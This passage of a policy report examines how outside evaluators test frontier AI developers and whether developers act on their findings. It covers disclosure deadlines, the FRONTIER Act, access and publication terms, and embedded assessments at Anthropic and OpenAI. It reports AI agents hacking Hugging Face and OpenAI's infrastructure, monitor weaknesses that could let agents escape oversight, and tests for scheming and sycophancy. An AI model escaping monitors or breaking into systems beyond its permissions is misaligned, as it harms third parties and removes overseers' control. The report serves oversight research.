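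The same arithmetic makes a fix hard to confirm. If the flaw still worked 5% of the time, the engineers would need 59 attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts. Researchers can make a fix easier to confirm by reporting how many times they tried and how often they succeeded, instead of sending one alarming transcript.

Even a confirmed fix may not last, because developers usually can't find and change the exact cause of a bad answer the way a programmer can with a bug. Instead, they train the model further or add a filter, and the weakness may return in the next model. Flaws listed as fixed therefore need retesting whenever the developer changes the model.

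A fixed 45-day deadline for publishing everything would be a mistake. If a developer needs months of retraining to fix a flaw, publishing a working method of exploiting it after 45 days would mostly help attackers, including those targeting other companies' models. A better rule might set a date for publishing the flaw's existence, its severity and the developer's response, but allow the method to be withheld for longer. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI already asks for time to repair flaws before publication, and a set date would keep that time from becoming indefinite.

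### A public tally of recommendations

Disclosure deadlines suit flaws that someone can fix, but many findings lead to recommendations that an organisation change how it works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long experience of making such recommendations. It can't order agencies to follow them, so it repeatedly asks them to act.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists each of its recommendations on its website as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. Its staff look for evidence of a change before they close a recommendation as implemented. US law also gives the head of the agency concerned 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done. GAO marks the most important recommendations as priorities and writes to agency heads about them every year, which partly solves the problem that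 a simple tally counts trivial and serious recommendations equally.

After four years, agencies have typically implemented about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations. This rate isn't comparable to the 27% of tested changes that US cities adopted in the study by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos. GAO's auditors know that their success rate will be public, which gives them a reason to recommend changes that agencies can make and have largely accepted. Agencies also comment on drafts, so both sides have a chance to remove unworkable proposals before they're counted. Some agencies would have made the changes anyway. No group of agencies receives GAO's recommendations without follow-up, so the rate can't show how much the follow-up adds.

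Congress also sets the agencies' budgets, which gives the agencies a motive that AI developers don't have. Four years is far too long for AI, because developers replace their leading models within months.

Still, the method would be simple to copy. METR's list of its 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, with a status for each, is already a small version of it. If evaluators kept such a list for every engagement and updated it when the next model came out, outsiders could calculate an adoption rate for at least some developers. They would still have to consider that a high rate might reflect recommendations that were easy to adopt, especially when the evaluator depends on the developer for access.

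### A duty to be evaluated and a duty to respond

Laws could replace some of this informal pressure, but most current and proposed rules do much more to require outside evaluation than to require anyone to act on the results.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The clause on independent external evaluators, in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, covers who conducts the tests. It allows exceptions, for example when a developer searched early but found no qualified evaluator. Elsewhere, the code has signatories go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, so an alarming external result can stop a release only through the developer's own judgement.

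Charnock and colleagues list Illinois' SB 315 among the regulatory requirements that mention third parties. Section 10(a)(5) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Section 10(d) requires them to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10.

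The Illinois audit may improve uptake indirectly. If a company promises in its framework to consider every outside finding before release, an auditor could check whether it did. But a company that followed its own procedure could presumably reject an evaluator's warning and still pass the audit. Neither provision alone requires the company to respond to the warning.

Two California bills from 2025 focused more on auditors and certifiers. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence in some lawsuits, which would give them a financial reason to satisfy the certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. These measures might make audits more trustworthy, but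 they wouldn't make developers respond to them. Neither bill became law in 2025.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to creating a duty to respond, but is only a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has three sponsors from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says the bill turns one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September.

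The bill treats developers differently by size. "Large" developers are those that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor could recommend improvements, and the developer would have to publish a redacted report, but the provision doesn't require a response to the recommendations.

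"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would face a stricter system. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. Every report would start a timetable:

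| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The evaluator sends its report, with any recommended corrective actions, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the evaluator in writing what it has done or intends to do |
| 7 days after that | The evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate |
| Day 30 | The developer sends the department a summary of the findings and the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

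A developer that breaks these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. If it sent its written answer ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million.

This timetable would remove two of the obstacles that evaluators describe. A developer couldn't lose a report unnoticed, because the government would already have it. It also couldn't settle the matter with a vague assurance, because the evaluator would assess its answer. An evaluator that later found the developer's account was no longer accurate would have seven days to send a new report, starting another round of responses. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had carried out the corrective actions.

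The bill requires developers to respond to evaluators, but it is less clear about whether they must do what the evaluators recommend. The provisions on assessments set no specific penalty for a response that the evaluator considers inadequate. The bill directs officials to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase appears among the rules for licensing evaluators and may refer to the evaluators' own mistakes. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and most findings will fall well short of that threshold. Such a risk is a present or impending danger of, for example, materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident.

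There is a good argument for requiring developers only to answer recommendations, not to adopt them all, since evaluators make mistakes and a developer may know of a better remedy. Under the bill, evaluators judge risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent people could easily disagree about that comparison. Requiring developers to adopt every recommendation would give a great deal of power to whichever evaluator they had hired.

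The bill would also change evaluators' incentives when they write recommendations. An evaluator could lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Evaluators would then have a strong reason to make specific recommendations, which many now fail to do. They would also have a reason to protect themselves by listing every precaution they could think of, which could make the important recommendations hard to find.

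The public would see only part of the exchange. The developer would have to publish the evaluator's report and justify any redactions, but its response and the evaluator's opinion of that response would go to the Commerce Department. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the department from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could work out how often developers act on findings, but outsiders would see the recommendations without a reliable way to learn whether developers followed them. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to publish a redacted version of their response too.

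## How the terms between developers and evaluators differ

Until a law like the FRONTIER Act takes effect, developers and evaluators mostly set their own terms, which affect what an evaluator can find and who learns of it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to one or pays for one, and that the company controls the terms either way.

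### Five kinds of relationship

Developers work with government institutes, non-profits, paid contractors and occasionally each other, while some researchers test models without asking the developer. The table gives the usual terms for each arrangement. Most contracts are private, so the terms of individual projects may differ from those shown.

| Evaluator | Who chooses the question | Access | Who pays | Who may publish | Who may redact | Who must answer the findings |
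|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute with an agreement | Mostly the institute, sometimes jointly | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Taxpayers | Institute and developer each publish an account | Terms rarely public | Nobody |
| Non-profit given access | Varies by project | Unreleased models, internal documents, some staff | Donors, with free use of models from developers | The non-profit, sometimes only with the developer's approval | The developer, for confidential material | Nobody |
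| Paid contractor | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract provides | The developer | Often only with the developer's approval | The developer | Nobody, unless the contract says so |
| Another developer | The company doing the testing | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Presumably each company pays its own costs | Each company | No known right | Nobody |
| Uninvited researcher | The researcher | The public product, or published weights | The researcher, an employer or a grant | The researcher, at some legal risk | Nobody | Nobody |

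None of these relationships normally requires a developer to respond to a finding. Anthropic voluntarily answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in early 2026. An evaluator's influence therefore depends heavily on access, publication and money. Terms that increase uptake often reduce the evaluator's independence.

### Choosing the question and getting access

A developer that chooses the question usually needs the answer to make a decision, so it is more likely to use it. But it can also avoid questions that might have awkward answers. An uninvited researcher can ask anything, but may spend months on a flaw that the developer has already found.

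Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise for the licensed evaluators that some US states want to create. Before testing, the evaluator would write down the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. A company that refused to hand over some of this evidence would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would settle any dispute. The evaluator could also conclude that it had too little evidence, so a company couldn't get a clean result by withholding documents.

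The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for access, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. An evaluator should at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally study its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over its methods and how it presents the results.

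Better access should help uptake, because an evaluator that can see how a safeguard works can tell the developer what to repair. Better access also gives the evaluator more to lose if the developer ends the relationship. Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about granting it. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

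Adan and colleagues separate control over the design of a test from control over the models, computing power and funding it needs. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, those that designed their own tests but relied on others for these resources were at most partly independent. This partly follows from the definitions, since an evaluator counts as fully independent only if it can keep working without risking its access. But the distinction fits frontier testing well. METR can write its own questionnaires but needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

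Government institutes have a similar problem. UK AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it could lose access to OpenAI's next model if OpenAI dislikes a result, though its staff would keep their salaries. Institutes also differ in whether they run the models themselves. An international network of institutes has published three joint testing exercises, and the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, but there is no record of it running a model. A finding about fraud in Kiswahili may therefore reach a developer only if a richer country's institute includes the tests.

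### Publication, redaction and a duty to answer

A developer can redact a document before the evaluator reads it or only before the public does, and the evaluator can judge the evidence better in the second case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic showed the evaluator in 2026, including an internal review of the risk report, five passages missing from the public version, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could take this material into account, so readers were better off than if it had seen only the public version, even though they couldn't check the material themselves.

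A right to approve publication is more worrying than a right to remove trade secrets, because a developer could use it to block criticism. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. This would protect confidential details while warning readers when important evidence is missing.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions. This applies to any outside test. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which a company would have to document either its corrections or its reasons for disputing a finding. The evaluator would then retest, and unresolved problems would stay on the record. The company and an oversight body would see the full report, but the public would get only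 a formal statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Developers would have a clearer duty to respond, although readers might learn less than they do from METR's published reviews.

### One evaluator and four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which makes it an unusual chance to compare developers. METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's practices as well as its models, and did not tie the work to a product release.

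All four companies provided two things:

- **Models.** Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning.
- **Information.** Each shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

METR collected some of this through a detailed questionnaire it designed, which Charnock and colleagues say revealed information missing from public documents. Companies also reported some incidents to METR privately, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). Anthropic went further than the others by letting a METR researcher test its monitoring from inside the company, under a separate arrangement that an Anthropic employee had initiated.

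METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report, which it published in May 2026. The companies approved which of their non-public information could appear in the public report. Unlike some earlier agreements, the agreements with METR gave the companies no right to approve the report itself. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

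The companies still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without public notice. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that didn't meet this standard.

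METR says its need for good working relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. As a result, the report doesn't show which of the four competitors monitored its AI agents best, though it does show that all four were willing to accept similar terms.

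Letting companies leave quietly was probably a sensible concession for a first attempt. Companies risked little by joining, and METR got access that it could hardly have demanded. But readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left after seeing its private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

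The terms may also have weakened the pressure to act. In the Gender Shades audit, companies could see their error rates next to their competitors', which may have encouraged them to improve. METR gave up that source of pressure, and its summary mentions no requirement that the companies respond. A company could still have used its private report to fix problems. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026, when it could ask each company what it had changed since the first.

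The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to outside audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. Neither judgement covers how often the companies act on what outsiders find.

### When developers test each other

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's public models. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its own models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, they checked whether the models would, for example, help with misuse, undermine oversight, or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

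Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved as well as its own models or better. It had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse, and found some sycophancy in both companies' models. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models followed the correct instructions well when instructions conflicted, but did less well against jailbreaks. On tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend, the Claude 4 models did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

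Both companies said that their newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out after the tests, had improved on the ones tested. The tests may not have caused the improvement, since the companies may have finished most of the training before they saw each other's results. PYMNTS reports no specific change that either company made in response.

A competitor has advantages as an evaluator. Its staff know how to test large models, and a finding from a respected competitor may be hard to dismiss. The company being tested can also copy the competitor's methods, which would be a lasting kind of uptake even if the company never fixed a particular flaw.

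Developers that test each other's models aren't independent evaluators. They may look for faults that would embarrass a competitor, or avoid finding them because the competitor will publish next. Anthropic compared OpenAI's reasoning models favourably with its own, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to embarrass OpenAI, but leniency is harder to rule out. Developers are also unlikely to show each other their training methods, so these tests probably won't cover much beyond public models.

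### Researchers who test without permission

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Safety researchers may need to make such attempts, but Adan and colleagues note that people who do so risk losing access or facing legal threats.

An invited evaluator can safely try attacks that might get an uninvited researcher's account banned halfway through a study. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, for example, OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts.

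Terms of service meant to stop attackers can also deter researchers, even if the developer never sues anyone. A university's lawyers may advise against a project, or a student may worry about losing an account needed for other work. Some researchers will drop the study, which can keep the developer from learning about a flaw. Others may finish it but publish under a false name, which makes it harder for the developer to ask how the attack worked.

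A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. It would need to cover both lawsuits and account bans, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model. Researchers including Shayne Longpre called for one in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that clear safe harbours for outside evaluators could reveal more than developers disclose on their own. The report, requested by California's governor, sets out principles without supporting any particular bill.

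Criminals could claim to be researchers, but clear conditions would deal with much of this problem. The rules could require researchers to report a flaw privately before publishing it, leave other customers' data alone, and withhold instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. A developer could still suspend an account that looked dangerous, as long as the researcher had a quick way to appeal.

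If a company alone decides which researchers qualify for protection, it could accept friendly researchers and exclude its critics. A law with general criteria would be fairer, and would also cover companies that refuse to promise protection voluntarily.

A safe harbour would mainly make researchers more independent. They could put their names to their reports and could set publication deadlines with less fear of retaliation. Developers would probably receive more reports. A safe harbour wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or require developers to fix what researchers find.

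### Who should pay for an evaluation

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. According to METR, it has never taken funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months.

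METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR prioritises independence and trustworthiness. It also needs a lot of money, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR needs people who understand those details well enough to challenge the arguments, and it competes with the developers to hire such people.

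METR refuses payment from developers but accepts substantial free use of their models. This is less of a problem than a salary from OpenAI would be, and METR could presumably pay for public models if a company stopped providing them. Refusing payment removes the financial conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy with donations.

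Other evaluators take money from the companies they assess, which is how most financial audits work. The company that profits from the model then pays for the test, and evaluation can grow without waiting for donors. A company may also take a report more seriously after paying for it, although there is no good evidence that AI developers do. The disadvantage is that the evaluator may want to be hired again. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they test.

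The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't ban payment altogether. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter with more than 100 signatures. It covers evaluators working inside companies, but its first three conditions would make sense for outside work too:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.
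2. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the wider terms.

A contractor on a fixed fee could meet the first condition, but another frontier developer could not. The rule on other business may be the most demanding, because it could exclude large consulting firms. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to create an evaluation practice. That practice might not qualify, depending on what else Accenture does for Anthropic.

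A developer can easily evade a ban on rewards for favourable findings without breaking any contract, by paying the full fee for a critical report and then hiring a different evaluator next time. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He says the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from shaping a current evaluation. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

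Requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and major donors' investments would be an easy way to close some of these gaps. But excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave few experienced evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and similar views about AI risk. An evaluator who takes no money from a company could still judge former colleagues leniently, or overlook a risk that nobody in their circle takes seriously.

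Some proposals would let companies pay without choosing who evaluates them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and too small to support a large field, and that frontier companies should pay into a common fund. METR, a well-known non-profit, has raised $71 million, but a new evaluator without its reputation may find it much harder to raise money.

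The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. This would be convenient, since many likely contributors are members, but an industry body that also selected the evaluators would bring back much of the original problem. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate funders from evaluators. In their design, a fund administrator would choose a panel to review a disputed finding, and a protected reserve would pay for the review. The company then couldn't respond to an unwelcome result by seeking a more favorable second opinion.

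A common fund would help evaluators' independence more than it would help uptake. A company might give less attention to a report it hadn't commissioned, especially if the evaluator's question wasn't relevant to any decision the company had to make. The fund would therefore work better if companies had to respond to each finding.

Governments are beginning to define independence. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply for official recognition by showing their expertise, independence and methods, but doesn't require any developer to use them. AB 1405 gives auditors until 2029 to register. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and the auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, this rule presumably allows audit fees, but it might rule out investments or other contracts.

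### xAI and Chinese developers

xAI, also called SpaceXAI, has given METR access and free use of its models. But METR doesn't list it among the companies that have piloted risk assessments, and it isn't one of the four in the Frontier Risk Report. This doesn't show that xAI refused, because METR may not have asked it, and any company could have left the project silently.

xAI has since made supportive statements. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk has signalled general support for evaluators working inside companies. Huo lists SpaceXAI among the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 and so promised to work with an outside assessor. Neither statement commits xAI to particular terms on access, publication or responding to findings.

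No Chinese developer took part in the Frontier Risk Report or appears among the companies that Huo says signed the accord. Outsiders can still test some Chinese models, because several developers publish their weights. METR says in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

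Published weights give an evaluator a lot of independence. Nobody can revoke access or demand to approve the report, and the evaluator can train the model further to see what it might do without safeguards. But testing published weights normally happens too late to affect the release, and it doesn't show how the developer uses more advanced models internally. Unless the evaluator has a contact at the developer, the developer may never read the results.

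## Evaluators working inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outside evaluators access to its internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. This is the closest AI counterpart to partnered research in health services. The developer's engineers can explain how a system works and supply data, and they can hear about problems before the evaluators finish their report. Unlike most partners in health research, the developer is also the subject of the study.

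Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need roughly the access of employees who do similar risk assessments. Many risks depend on things that exist only inside the company, such as which tasks its AI agents get, what permissions they have and how closely anyone monitors them. A developer could let outsiders remotely test a copy of these systems, but the real ones change constantly and outsiders couldn't easily check that the copy matched. Evaluators on the premises could also test a proposed fix under real conditions.

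METR and Redwood Research carried out the first three assessments of this kind between March and August 2026. METR worked alone at Anthropic and with Redwood Research at OpenAI.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available for questions and feedback throughout. In this exercise and a later one at OpenAI, evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents escape the companies' monitoring or restrictions.

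METR says that Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses, but does not say how many remained or whether anyone outside the company retested the fixes. It adds that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR was reviewing at about the same time.

The exercise also gave Anthropic records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small set of test questions about attack strategies. METR expects both to help Anthropic improve its monitoring. They may matter more than the individual fixes, because Anthropic could reuse them whenever it changes a monitor.

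Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff could read even a redacted version. METR included a longer public account in its Frontier Risk Report in May. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that working inside a company can reveal problems an ordinary test would miss, although it comes from an organisation that wants more such access.

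### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI brought in outsiders while it was still investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract.

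OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. After the team raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had put together its data, the company invited the team back on 5 and 6 August. The team pointed out in a second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited it again on 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set. Wijk and colleagues say the additional data greatly strengthened their report.

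OpenAI responded to two criticisms within about two weeks, which is quick uptake. But the criticisms were about the evidence for the investigation, not how OpenAI ran its agents.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI asked for.) The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The team therefore couldn't say whether OpenAI was fixing the right things.

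METR had published its own ideas about such investigations on 28 July, the day before the first visit. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wants investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and its staff answered the team's questions. But Charnock and colleagues note that the team couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

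The team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

Under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood could publish a general description of the scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

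OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the team's 91-page report. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation partly informed OpenAI's report, which suggests conceptual use, but they didn't see that report before it was published. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. The attack itself gave the company ample reason to do this, so it is hard to credit the change to the investigators.

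### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also ran a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the premises.

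METR and Redwood published a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. They could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI had agreed to a less strict rule with them that same summer for the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, which went further than Anthropic's claim in March. The evaluators hadn't verified this. They had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. By the time the weaknesses became public, the system had probably changed a good deal, and the people who knew how to test it had left.

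### What the companies pledged in September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he saw them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, and that he promised an ongoing arrangement. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access."

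Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and commits them to less than Altman's pledge of 12 September, since an assessor could complete the independent assessment it calls for by reading documents in a meeting room for a week. As thezvi points out, OpenAI cited the Accord in its November announcement but didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well have met its commitment under the Accord without keeping that pledge.

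### Anthropic's terms with Accenture and METR

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. It acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting or funding.

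Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. Tom's Guide reports that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The joint group is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule on other business. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, a damaging report could cost Accenture much more than one evaluation contract.

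The terms Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October are much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

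UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR may describe the nature of each redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A month earlier, METR had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

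Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and in October METR was the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Accenture was evidently not at the highest level by then, despite Anthropic's description of what embedded evaluators would receive, perhaps because it had not started.

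### OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models. It said the four organizations would receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's two, based on reports by the press and thezvi of the companies' and evaluators' announcements.

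| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | No end date reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys models | No end date reported | Evaluators can speak with staff | Reporting standards not settled |
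| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Pre-approved staff, others through OpenAI | Two reports, with redaction of confidential material |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | No dates reported | No details reported | No details reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Pre-approved researchers | No results on models used only internally |
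| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No dates reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work goes on |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine oversight, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also gets to approve members of the evaluators' teams.

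Separate rules cover Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers would at least know that Apollo had heard something it couldn't report.

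METR received less than it had proposed. In October it had suggested that evaluators studying a developer's models should ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which envisioned a broad survey of misalignment. The agreement covers one training run, within which METR will set its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. OpenAI and METR also want a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but hadn't agreed on its scope.

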